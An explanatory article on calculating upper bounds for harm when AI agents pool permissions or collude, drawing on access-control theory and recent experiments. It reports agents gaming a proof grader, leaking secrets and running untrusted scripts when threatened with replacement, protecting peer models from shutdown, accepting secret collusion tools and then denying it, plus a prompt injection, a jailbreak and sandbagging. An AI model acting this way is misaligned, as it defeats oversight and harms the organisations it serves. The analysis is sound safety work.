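# Upper bounds on the harm AI agents could do by pooling permissions or information

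## What an upper bound on collusion risk is

An upper bound on collusion risk is a figure that the harm from a group of AI agents cannot exceed, as long as certain stated assumptions hold. An agent here is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by sending mail, searching a database or preparing a payment. Organisations can run several agents that share files or exchange messages, and such a group may be able to do damage that no member could do alone. Analysts work out the bound from what the surrounding system lets the agents do, so they do not need to know what the agents are likely to do. Most of the theory comes from computer security, where researchers have studied since the 1970s what a set of untrusted programs could achieve together.

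### Agents, permissions and channels

An imaginary company, with limits chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, has handed part of its office work to four agents. Reader can see 40,000 customer records and write to a shared notebook. Publisher can read the notebook and send people outside the company up to 200 messages a day, each up to 500 characters long. Payer can prepare up to 20 payments a day of up to $5,000 each. Approver can read the notebook and the queue of prepared payments, and must approve each payment before its money moves.

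Each "can" in that description is a permission: an action the system lets an agent take directly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models agent systems in general this way. Each agent has a language model, some tools and a memory, and apart from replying to users, it can affect things only by calling a tool or sending a message to another agent. This makes an upper bound possible, because software outside the model can inspect each call and refuse it. Whatever text Payer produces, a payment system that enforces the limit will refuse the twenty-first payment of the day.

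An agent's authority is broader than its permissions because it includes every effect the agent can cause, directly or through other agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, illustrates the difference with two computer users. Alice has permission to read the password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions haven't changed. Similarly, Publisher has no permission to open customer records, but it can read them all if Reader copies them into the notebook. An auditor who checks each agent's permissions separately will miss this access.

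A coalition is any set of two or more agents whose combined actions someone wants to bound. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) assigns a coalition the union of its members' capabilities, which is everything that at least one member can do.

The members also need some way to affect one another. A channel is anything that one agent can affect and another can observe. The notebook is an obvious example. Other channels are hidden, meaning that nobody provided or listed them as a means of communication. For instance, if Approver can choose when to release a payment, the timing could carry a signal to whoever receives the money. Miller and Shapiro deliberately exclude hidden channels because they analyse models of systems, not the machines that run them. An upper bound calculated their way therefore covers only the channels in the model.

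### Collusion with or without intent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Economists and lawyers usually mean something narrower: secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. The paper uses a broader definition partly because it may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur when agents communicate in ways quite unlike human speech. And agents that share a goal may cooperate in unwanted ways even though there is no competition between them to suppress.

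To find an upper bound, the analyst assumes that the members of the coalition take the most damaging sequence of actions their permissions allow, whatever their intent, and works out the result. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in the address field of a record. Reader follows it and copies the records into the notebook, and Publisher fails to recognise them as customer data and mails them out. Reader was hijacked and Publisher made a mistake, but the same 40,000 customers lose their privacy as they would if the two had colluded.

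Ji and colleagues describe two attacks on Android phones that differ in this respect. In a "confused deputy" attack, an app without permission to read the phone's location gets a more privileged app to provide it. In a colluding attack, one app reads the user's mail credentials and passes them to a second app that has internet access. An investigator would want to know which attack had happened, because the fixes differ. The upper bound needs to cover both, and it holds whether or not experiments show that agents tend to collude.

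The drawback of this generality is that the calculation counts everything the agents could do, including much that they may never do.

### Bounds, forecasts and test results

Someone might make any of these statements about Payer and Approver:

- The two cannot steal more than $100,000 in a day, as long as the payment system enforces its limits. This is an upper bound.
- Theft by the two will probably come to less than $1,000 over the next year. This is a forecast.
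- In a trial, a security team got the two to pay $15,000 in a day to an account that the team controlled. This is a test result, and so a lower bound.

Like the company, the forecast and the trial are hypothetical. Let *W* be the true worst case for one day. The trial shows that *W* is at least $15,000, and the bound puts it at no more than $100,000. The forecast does not limit *W*, because it concerns what is likely, and a worst case can be very unlikely.

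The statements also fail in different ways. A theft of $20,000 tomorrow would count heavily against the forecast and raise the floor set by the trial, but it would be consistent with the bound. A theft of $120,000 would refute the bound and prove that one of its assumptions was false, perhaps the assumption that the payment system enforced the limit.

It is dangerous to treat a clean test result as an upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that tests can establish only lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities, and cites Barnett and Thiergart, who made the same point in 2024. The usual explanation is that the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that would bring the capability out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a recent system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when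 users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. A model can also deliberately score low. Van der Weij and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning can make a model roughly imitate the results of a weaker one.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds and adding a conservative safety margin. This is sensible, but the size of the margin is a judgement, and adding even a generous margin to a lower bound does not produce an upper bound.

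The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, in its discussion of chemical and biological risks, that evaluations generally assess individual tools, so they are less applicable to real workflows that might involve several AI systems. The report says it is unclear whether such evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a test showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it. Forecasting requires evidence about how agents tend to behave as well as what they can do.

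### Sound and tight bounds

An upper bound is sound if it is never below the true worst case, and tight if it is close to the true worst case. Engineers of real-time software, which has to finish its work before a deadline, need bounds that are both. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a 2008 survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, compares two ways of finding the longest time a program can take. The first, which most of industry used, is to run the program many times and record the slowest run. This generally underestimates the worst case, because the inputs that produce it may never come up. The second is to analyse a simplified model of the program and its hardware that covers every possible run. Only methods of this second kind can guarantee a bound, but the simplification loses information, which puts the bound above the true worst case.

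Three figures might serve as an upper bound on what Payer and Approver could steal in a day. The largest daily total in last year's payment log, say $38,000, is unsound because it shows only what was paid, and they could steal more. Twenty payments at the $5,000 limit total $100,000, which is sound and as tight as a bound can be, because Payer could prepare twenty false payments at the limit and Approver could pass them all. The company's bank balance, say $30 million, is also sound, but it is useless for deciding whether to halve the payment limit or add a second approver, because neither change would affect it.

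An exact worst case would be even better, but no general method can compute it for every system of agents. Wilhelm and colleagues note that even a general method for bounding running times would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing restricted programs, with fixed limits on loops and recursion.

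Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove similar results for agents. No algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but it remains intractable in the worst case. They also prove that no filter can block every program equivalent to the dangerous one while blocking nothing else. Their proof does not rule out a filter that blocks all of those programs along with many harmless ones. An upper bound likewise accepts false alarms to avoid missing a danger. In Miller and Shapiro's version, nobody can generally predict whether Bob will gain a permission, but a conservative bound can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

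Franco and Gershenson's argument implies that a list of approved tools restricts very little once it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because a dangerous program can then arrive as data. None of the four office agents has an interpreter. If one did, the analyst would have to count everything the code could reach among that agent's permissions.

An upper bound that leaves too many outcomes possible can itself do harm. According to Miller and Shapiro, thirty years of formal security research considered only permissions, and so in effect assumed that every program was hostile (they call the result an arrangement-only bound). The assumption was safe, but it led researchers to "prove" that a whole family of access-control systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as withdrawing a right once granted. Programmers had already built systems of that kind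 that enforced these policies, using small trusted programs whose behaviour the proofs had ignored.

### Why bounds on single agents do not add up

Bounding each agent's harm separately and adding the results can miss harm that the agents could do together. Let *H(S)* be the most harm possible when the agents in a set *S* do anything their permissions allow and all the other agents do their jobs. Reader's job includes keeping customer records out of the notebook, and Publisher's includes sending no customer data outside. Payer should prepare only payments that the company owes, and Approver should reject any others.

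| Agents free to misbehave (*S*) | Most records disclosed | Most money stolen in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | $0 |
| Publisher | 0 | $0 |
| Payer | 0 | $0 |
| Approver | 0 | $0 |
| Reader and Publisher | 40,000 | $0 |
| Payer and Approver | 0 | $100,000 |
| All four | 40,000 | $100,000 |

Reader alone can fill the notebook with records, but it cannot send them outside, and Publisher will not send them. Publisher alone can write to anyone, but it has no records to send. Payer alone can prepare twenty false payments, but Approver will reject them all. Approver alone can approve anything in the queue, but the queue holds only genuine payments.

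The four zeros add up to zero, but the true figures are 40,000 records and $100,000 a day. Multiplying by a safety factor would not help, because any multiple of zero is zero. The method fails because the zero for Reader is correct only if Publisher does its job, and the zero for Publisher is correct only if Reader does its job. When both misbehave at once, neither condition holds.

The figure of 40,000 records has no time limit. Publisher's 200 messages of 500 characters each total 100,000 characters a day, or 2.5 characters per record, so sending out all the records in full would take more than a day.

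Spera states the general point as a theorem and gives an example that anyone can verify by hand. One agent holds one capability, another agent holds a second, and a forbidden outcome requires both. Neither agent can reach the outcome alone, but together they can. This failure can arise only if some step in the system has more than one prerequisite, such as having to be both prepared and approved. Spera concedes that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades, and claims novelty only for the formal treatment of AI agents. He is the sole author and writes from a company, and a provisional patent covers his methods, which is some reason to want independent checks of his larger claims.

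A similar problem arises in bounding how long software takes to run. On modern processors, the time an instruction takes can depend on what ran before it, so analysts can no longer rely on adding up the bounds for a program's parts. Wilhelm and colleagues report that on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a delay in fetching one instruction can make the whole task finish sooner, because it stops the processor from acting on a wrong prediction that would have taken more time. An analyst who assumes the slowest case at every step may therefore underestimate the worst case for the whole task.

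Adding the bounds for separate groups of agents is safe when the groups cannot help one another. In the office, the bound for Reader and Publisher plus the bound for Payer and Approver equals the bound for all four, but partly by luck. The two pairs are connected, since Approver can read the notebook, and the sum is correct only because each pair can already do the most damage of its kind that the limits allow. Treating all four as one coalition removes the need for this coincidence. *H* never falls when *S* grows, because a larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can while its extra members carry on with their jobs.

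## Choosing the harm, the coalition and the odds

Payer and Approver can steal at most $100,000 in a day, but the same permissions allow them to steal $3 million over 30 days. Before calculating a bound, an analyst has to choose the period, the unit of harm and the list of agents that might take part. To estimate the risk from that bound, the analyst also has to estimate how likely those agents are to act together.

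### The unit and the period

The office example measures harm in customer records disclosed and dollars stolen. A company whose agents maintain computers might count systems altered. The bound doesn't cover any harm that the chosen units leave out. Publisher acting alone scores zero for both records and money, but it could send 200 insulting messages a day. A company worried about such messages would need another unit with its own bound.

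The analyst must also decide whose losses count. Franco and Gershenson prove their results without defining danger, which they consider more an ethical question than a computational one. In their example, Alice may consider a program safe because it damages Bob and spares her. Similarly, if Approver refused every genuine payment in the queue, suppliers would go unpaid, but a bound on money stolen from the company would not change.

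Putting a price on each record would combine the two units, but the result would depend heavily on the price. The 40,000 records are worth four times as much as a day's theft at $10 each, but less than half as much at $1. Keeping two separate bounds lets decision-makers apply their own prices.

A sensible period is the longest time that could pass before somebody notices the harm and stops it. If an accountant checks the payments only at the end of each month, a daily bound understates what the company could lose before anyone intervenes. A bound on leaked records has no time limit, because nobody can recall a record once it is out. The analyst must also say how much of a record has to leak before it counts, since a name with a bank account number may do much more damage than a name alone.

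### Which agents to count

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a group of models can be harmful even if each one passes a safety test separately. In one experiment, an adversary wanted working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus could write good code but refused to include the hole. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, usually complied but often could not write code that did the job. So the adversary had Claude write a harmless version and Llama edit the hole in. On 300 such tasks, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone managed more than about 3%.

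The experiment has some weaknesses. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, and not every weak model was harmless on its own. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Claude. Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because a better way of dividing the work might succeed more often.

In their set-up, several copies of one model are no more useful than a single copy, since the adversary gains only from models with different strengths. This does not apply to the office example, where four copies of the same model could cause every harm because the agents have different permissions.

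Spera's theorem later generalized the point, and Franco and Gershenson reach the same conclusion about agents proven safe alone. Spera also examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step with more than one prerequisite. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, but the figure suggests that agents routinely combine capabilities.

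The coalition should therefore include every agent that could contribute to the harm, whatever its test results. How easily an analyst can list those agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts whole systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, as in the office, or several organisations may put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, there is no central authority, and agents may meet counterparties that nobody has identified.

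A bound can hold even if the list of outsiders is incomplete. Outsiders can take the company's money only through payments that Payer prepares and Approver approves, and the payment limits apply whatever the outsiders say to Payer. The analyst can therefore treat the outside world as one more member of the coalition, with unlimited skill but no permissions inside the company. This works only for harms that cannot bypass a limit the company enforces, so it would not cap what Publisher's correspondents could do to someone else.

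Reid and colleagues set out to show which failures can arise and who can prevent them, and they deliberately select the most salient failures rather than list them all. Their survey can help an analyst find an agent or channel that is missing from the model, but it cannot supply an upper bound, because a failure they left out might be worse than any they included. They also exclude failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. If an employee can approve payments by hand, an analyst of the office would have to add that employee's permissions to the calculation.

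### The full set and the smallest harmful coalitions

Adding agents to a coalition never lowers the worst-case harm, so the safest choice is to analyse the coalition of all agents. An upper bound on the harm it could do also holds for every smaller coalition.

However, adding an agent to the company can lower the bound for an existing coalition. Suppose the company adds a second approver, which must also consent to every payment. Payer and the original Approver can no longer steal anything between them, so the bound for that pair drops from $100,000 to zero. The bound for the full set is still $100,000, because the set now includes the second approver and all five agents together can still steal that much. A company that looked only at the full-set bound would see no benefit from any number of extra approvers.

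Small coalitions are more useful for deciding what to change. The four original agents can form eleven coalitions of two or more, and the seven that can do harm all contain either Reader and Publisher or Payer and Approver. Breaking up both pairs would stop all seven from doing harm. The company could do this, for instance, by cutting Publisher off from the notebook and giving approvals to a trusted person, provided that no hidden channel replaced the notebook.

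Spera proves a general version of this for capabilities. A coalition can reach a forbidden outcome exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that would become safe if any one capability were removed. Many different groups of agents may hold the same minimal unsafe set between them. If three agents could send mail outside the company, Reader could leak records with any of them, and the analyst would have to separate three pairs.

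Checking every coalition becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. A system of *n* agents has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 coalitions of two or more, which for 20 agents is 1,048,555. Only 1,330 of these are pairs (190) or trios (1,140). An analyst who wants just the highest bound for coalitions of up to three can skip the pairs, because every pair belongs to some trio that can do at least as much harm, but would need to check them to find the smallest harmful coalitions.

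### Assuming that at most k agents collude

Analysts can reduce both the bound and the work of calculating it by assuming that at most *k* agents will ever misbehave together. With two approvers, Payer could not help to steal anything if *k* = 2, but could again help to steal up to $100,000 if *k* = 3. No payment system enforces the assumed limit, so analysts need good evidence for it.

The assumption is weakest when the agents are copies of one model or read each other's messages. Copies are likely to share flaws, so a hidden instruction that hijacks one may well hijack the rest, and a shared notebook can deliver the instruction to all of them. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

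The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Each agent had an isolated workspace, but the group shared a bulletin board, direct messages and a library of every proof the grading software had accepted. The instructions forbade cheating.

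In about an hour the agents solved 37 problems legitimately. Then one agent redefined the symbols in a theorem, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the result and the system filed it in the library, where other agents found and copied the method. Less than half an hour later, they had used it to get the remaining 34 problems accepted.

Only 9% of the agents exploited the flaw from the start, and another 5% did so after first refusing. One of the latter had seen others cheat without consequence and reasoned that the warning against cheating looked like a bluff. Problems also locked to whoever submitted first, so honest agents had fewer left to work on as the cheating spread. The agents' choices were therefore not independent, and the 14% who cheated are far more than a *k* of two or three would allow. Raising *k* to 14 afterwards would not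 give an upper bound, because a test result is only a lower bound.

Another 24% of the agents resisted, and the remaining 62% never noticed the cheating. One resister confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, warned the others and filed a bug report. The Indian Express adds that agents audited the false proofs, staged boycotts and proposed repairs to the grader. So copies of one model can behave differently under the same instructions. But the resistance did not save any of the 34 problems, because the agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody monitored during the run, and the grader alone decided which proofs counted. An agent's refusal lowers the worst case only if the others need something from it, as Payer needs Approver's consent.

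The DeepMind researchers oppose cutting off communication because the agents used the same channels to expose the cheating, and because agents without legitimate channels may improvise hidden ones. They recommend channels that people can monitor, with graduated penalties for misconduct. This may well be good advice for running a swarm, but an analyst cannot subtract the benefit of communication from a bound on harm unless something guarantees that an honest agent will notice the cheating and be able to stop it.

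AE Studio, a software company, tested whether outsiders could recruit agents. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. On a forum, 24 other agents had the solution but demanded the token and required newcomers to run an untrusted setup script. Across 181 trials with this swarm, agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Among agents told that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents who were not threatened.

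The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking. A company could use several different models so that one trick is less likely to work on all of them, but this could also supply the complementary strengths that Jones and colleagues exploited.

### From harm to risk

Suppose Payer and Approver each have a 1% chance of taking part in a theft on any given day. If the two chances are independent, both take part on 0.01% of days. Multiplying by the $100,000 bound gives an expected loss of at most $10 a day.

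Without independence, the limit is much higher. The days on which both agents take part are among the days on which Payer does, and also among the days on which Approver does, so they cannot outnumber either:

P(both) ≤ min(P(Payer), P(Approver))

Here the smaller chance is 1%, so the bound on expected loss is $1,000 a day. The chance that both agents misbehave on a given day reaches 1% if they always misbehave on the same days, for example because one hidden instruction reaches them both. Over 30 days, the bound is $300 assuming independence and $30,000 without that assumption.

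Adding the second approver, also at 1%, widens the gap. The expected loss falls to at most 10 cents a day with independence, but the bound is still $1,000 without it. Making one agent more reliable lowers the bound in either case. If the original Approver's chance fell to 0.2%, the bound without independence would fall to $200.

The same arithmetic applies to the at-most-*k* assumption. If 20 agents each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, and the chances are independent, more than two misbehave on about 0.1% of days. Without independence, this could happen on up to 6.7% of days. An average of 0.2 agents misbehave per day, so days with at least three can make up no more than 0.2 ÷ 3 of all days.

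We have good reason to doubt that an agent and its reviewer are independent. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The results suggest that an agent may inflate its assessment of another agent if a poor assessment could get the other agent shut down.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied collusion between pairs of agents in two four-player games. They offered an agent a private channel or a strategic hint, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could decline without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

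In Liar's Bar, one of the games, players bluff about cards and only the next player can challenge a claim, a role a little like Approver's. In games between small open models, agents with the secret channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without it, and their scores roughly tripled. Most of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Measurements of each player's chance of misbehaving, taken before the alliance, would have missed this change.

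Even the 1% chance for a single agent is an estimate, and the $1,000 is an upper bound on expected loss only if neither agent's true chance exceeds 1%. The chance may also vary greatly with the circumstances. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer when the description called the tool unfair, but accepted the private channel every time when the description was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, accepted the channel in 6% of trials when it was described as unfair and in 100% when the description was neutral.

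An agent's history matters too. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports an exploratory test with one model, GPT-6-Luna, in which agents could approve work without seeing the log that a rule required. Agents that had already colluded approved work without the log in 50 of 60 cases, and fresh agents in 5 of 60. With the agents' channel closed, the colluders did so in only 4 of 60.

GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 trials, but at 95% confidence its true rate of failing to refuse could still be as high as 5.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, under conditions like those the agent will work in.

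The agents' own reports are likely to give too low a figure. In AE Studio's study, agents disclosed 15 of 117 script executions unprompted and admitted 109 when asked directly. Zeng and Rudzicz had four recent models report on whether they had accepted a secret tool, and three sometimes denied accepting it, almost always when the observer could not check the record. A company estimating the 1% should count from logs that the agents cannot edit.

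Testing under ordinary conditions can't establish the odds of harm if an attacker chooses what the agents read. Franco and Gershenson consider measuring safety as the probability that an agent will do something dangerous, given the inputs it can expect. They point out that this measure is useless against a malicious actor, who can search for inputs that ordinary use would never produce. A customer who finds wording that hijacks both Payer and Approver can send it every day. To allow for such a customer, the analyst has to set the joint chance at 100%, so the bound on expected loss becomes the full $100,000 a day.

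## Computing what a group could do with pooled permissions

The office has only four agents, so its worst cases are easy to spot, but a company with fifty agents needs a procedure. The simplest is to work out everything a single agent could do if it held all the coalition's permissions.

### The union of permissions

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every permission that at least one member holds, with any limit on its use.
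2. Add each effect whose prerequisites are all on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Use the limits to work out how much harm the listed effects allow.

Reader and Publisher together can read customer records and send messages outside the company, so step 2 adds disclosing records to the list. No limit stops the pair from eventually sending all 40,000 records, so that is the bound. Payer and Approver together can prepare and approve payments, so step 2 adds moving money, which the payment limits cap at $100,000 a day. Reader and Payer can neither send a message nor approve a payment, so the calculation gives zero for both harms.

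If using one permission never takes away another, the order in which step 2 adds effects does not matter. If using a permission sometimes takes away another, the analyst can ignore the loss, which may make the bound too high but will not make it too low.

Pooling also assumes that the members share everything perfectly. If the company removed the notebook, Reader and Publisher would have no listed way to exchange data, but their combined permissions would still include reading records and sending messages, so the bound would stay at 40,000. This assumption is pessimistic, but it means the bound already covers any hidden channel between the two. An analyst who wants a lower figure for the office without a notebook has to show that no hidden channel could replace the notebook.

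The list in step 1 must include everything an agent's tools can do, which may be far more than its work requires. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. On an ordinary Unix system, though, both programs run with all of the user's authority. If Reader fetched records by running commands under an employee's account, its entry in step 1 would be everything that employee can do.

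### Honest agents that can be deceived

Reader's bound of zero depended on Publisher recognising customer data and refusing to send it. But Reader could disguise customer records as a newsletter and leave a note asking Publisher to mail it to some subscribers. Publisher might then leak them while trying to do its job.

To cover deception, the analyst adds the permissions of every agent that the coalition can supply with information, directly or through other agents. The table assumes that a deceived agent will do anything its permissions allow, and that nobody outside the company helps.

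| Agents free to misbehave | Most harm if the others do their jobs | Most harm if the others can be deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | None | 40,000 records |
| Publisher | None | None |
| Payer | None | $100,000 a day |
| Approver | None | None |
| Reader and Payer | None | 40,000 records and $100,000 a day |
| Publisher and Approver | None | None |

Payer can put false payments in the queue and make them look genuine to Approver. Reader can also deceive Approver through the notebook, but it gains no money because it cannot make Payer prepare a false payment. Publisher and Approver stay at zero because no other agent in the office reads what they produce.

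An outsider can hide an instruction in a customer record that Reader reads, and Reader can pass it to Publisher and Approver through the notebook. If Payer works from invoices, a supplier can deceive it with a false one. Outsiders could then reach all four agents, so the bound is 40,000 records and $100,000 a day even if every agent is honest. The company can lower the bound by changing permissions or connections, or by proving that some agent cannot be deceived in a particular way.

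### The access graph

An access graph shows agents, files and other resources as points, and permissions as arrows between them. If the arrows follow the direction in which data or instructions can move, the office has these routes:

- customer records → Reader → notebook
- notebook → Publisher → people outside
- notebook → Approver → bank account
- Payer → queue → Approver → bank account

The analyst follows the arrows to find out whether one thing could affect another. The answer is "no" if there is no path and "maybe" if there is one, because the agents along it might never use it that way. Customer records might affect the bank account, because Reader could copy something into the notebook that changes Approver's decisions. They cannot affect Payer, because no arrow leads to it. Adding an arrow from people outside to Payer, to represent invoices, would change that "no" to a "maybe".

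Miller and Shapiro's arrangement-only bounds use only the current permissions and the rules for changing them. One kind limits the permissions an agent could ever gain, and the other limits its authority. If no agent in the office can hand its permissions to another, the first bound shows that Publisher can never gain permission to access the customer records. Under the second, Publisher might still have authority over them, because of the notebook. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defines permission, authority and the bounds on them for a small programming language.

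In many systems the agents can change the graph. Miller and Shapiro study systems in which a program can contact only the things it holds references to, and can pass those references on. If program A holds references to programs B and C, it can send B its reference to C, and B can then contact C. But a program can introduce two parties only if it already has access to both. If two parts of the graph are unconnected now, nothing the programs in them do can ever connect them.

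That guarantee fails if a program can gain access in some other way. A C++ program can turn a number into a reference to a place in memory, and Smalltalk and Java let programs communicate through shared variables that do not appear in the graph. Miller and Shapiro's model assumes that data gives an agent information but never access, which is false if an AI agent can find a working password in the notebook. An analyst would have to treat permission to read the page containing the password as permission to do whatever the password allows.

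Even a correct graph omits hidden channels, so a "no" does not rule them out. The graph also omits amounts, so the path from Payer to the bank account would look the same whether the payment limit were $5 or $5 million. When the answer is "maybe", the analyst still needs the limits to work out how many dollars could be lost.

### When the calculation can be done

If permissions never change, a computer can always finish searching the graph. But if agents can create new agents or files and pass permissions around, the graph may grow forever, so the search may never finish.

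Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists the party's rights over that thing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another party the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not already have it.

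No algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a given right can leak. The proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, out of permissions. Each row of the permissions table stands for one cell of the machine's memory, the rights in the table record the contents, and the commands carry out the machine's moves. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict this for every machine, so no algorithm can predict every leak. Even for some individual systems with a fixed set of commands, no algorithm can predict leaks from every starting table.

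The proof does not depend on how the agents behave, because the rules for changing permissions are complicated enough to act as a computer. The result therefore still matters when the analyst treats every agent as hostile, whereas Franco and Gershenson's result about predicting dangerous programs does not.

Despite Harrison and colleagues' result, an analyst may still be able to settle a particular case or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the result as proof that no system can be analysed. They read it as a warning that it is "depressingly easy" to design undecidable rules, and cite three protection systems for which researchers have found algorithms.

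Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. They admit these systems are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of an upper bound on the difficulty of this case.

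If agents can't create anything, an algorithm can always compute what the group could do, but it may be impractically slow. Suppose the office table has four rows, one for each agent, and eight columns, one for each of the four agents and four resources. With three kinds of right, the table has 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 entries that can each be present or absent, so there are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible tables. In the worst case, an exact search might have to examine a large share of them.

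An upper bound is much easier to calculate than an exact answer. The commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so extra rights never prevent an agent from doing something. The analyst can therefore ignore all deletions and let rights accumulate. A single extra row and column can represent everything the agents might create, collecting all the rights that any new agent or file could have. The office table then has 5 × 9 × 3 = 135 entries, so the calculation must stop after at most 135 additions. A right still missing from one of the original cells can never appear there, while a right that has been added may or may not be obtainable. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method will often raise false alarms on the tables that imitate Turing machines.

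Harrison and colleagues also advise removing reliable parties from the table before testing it. Otherwise the test may show only that a file's owner could give away access, which is already known. But removing an agent assumes that it will take no part at all, so this is safe only if the agent cannot be deceived into helping. For example, Payer can steal nothing if Approver is removed, but it can steal $100,000 a day if it can deceive Approver.

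### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this negative result. They fixed one small set of rules and looked for a fast algorithm for those rules alone. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four:

- **Take.** An agent with the take right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- **Grant.** An agent with the grant right over something can give it a copy of any of the agent's own rights.
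- **Create.** An agent can create a new agent or file, with any rights over it.
- **Remove.** An agent can give up any of its own rights.

Files can hold rights in this model, much as a drawer can hold a key, but only agents can apply the rules.

Suppose that Reader can read customer records and that Publisher has the grant right over Reader. Nothing gives Reader a take or grant right over Publisher. The graph has just two arrows, one from Publisher to Reader marked "grant" and one from Reader to the records marked "read". It may look as though rights can pass only from Publisher to Reader, but Snyder shows how two cooperating agents can reverse the flow. Applied to the office, his method works like this:

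1. Publisher creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Publisher gives Reader the grant right over the folder.
3. Reader grants the folder the right to read customer records.
4. Publisher takes that right from the folder.

Publisher can now read the records without further help. Even if the company replaced Reader with an honest agent and took away the notebook, Publisher could still leak all 40,000 records. A bound for Publisher alone, based only on its original permissions, would not have included this possible leak.

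Reader can pass a right to Publisher by putting it in the folder, where Publisher can take it out. If both could only take from the folder, neither could pass anything to the other, because the folder cannot act. An agent in the folder's place could pass the right between them, but only if it cooperated.

Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the general test for such a route, as a set of conditions for a recipient to gain a right it lacks. The right must already have a holder. Some agent must be that holder or be able to take the right from it through a chain of take rights. Some agent must also be the recipient or be able to deliver the right to it. A suitable chain must link these two agents. Agents joined directly by take or grant rights, in either direction, can share everything they hold. Where only files lie between two agents, the rights along the path must let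 one agent put things where the other can get them. A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though agents can create as many new files as they like.

Information can spread further than rights. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop uses a second set of four rules to track how it spreads. The first covers an agent that reads what another has written to a shared place, as Publisher does with the notebook. The second covers an agent that reads from another agent that is itself reading the information. The third covers an agent that reads something and writes it elsewhere, and the fourth covers two agents that write information onward in turn. Under these rules, records can travel from Reader to Publisher and then outside, although neither agent has a take or grant right.

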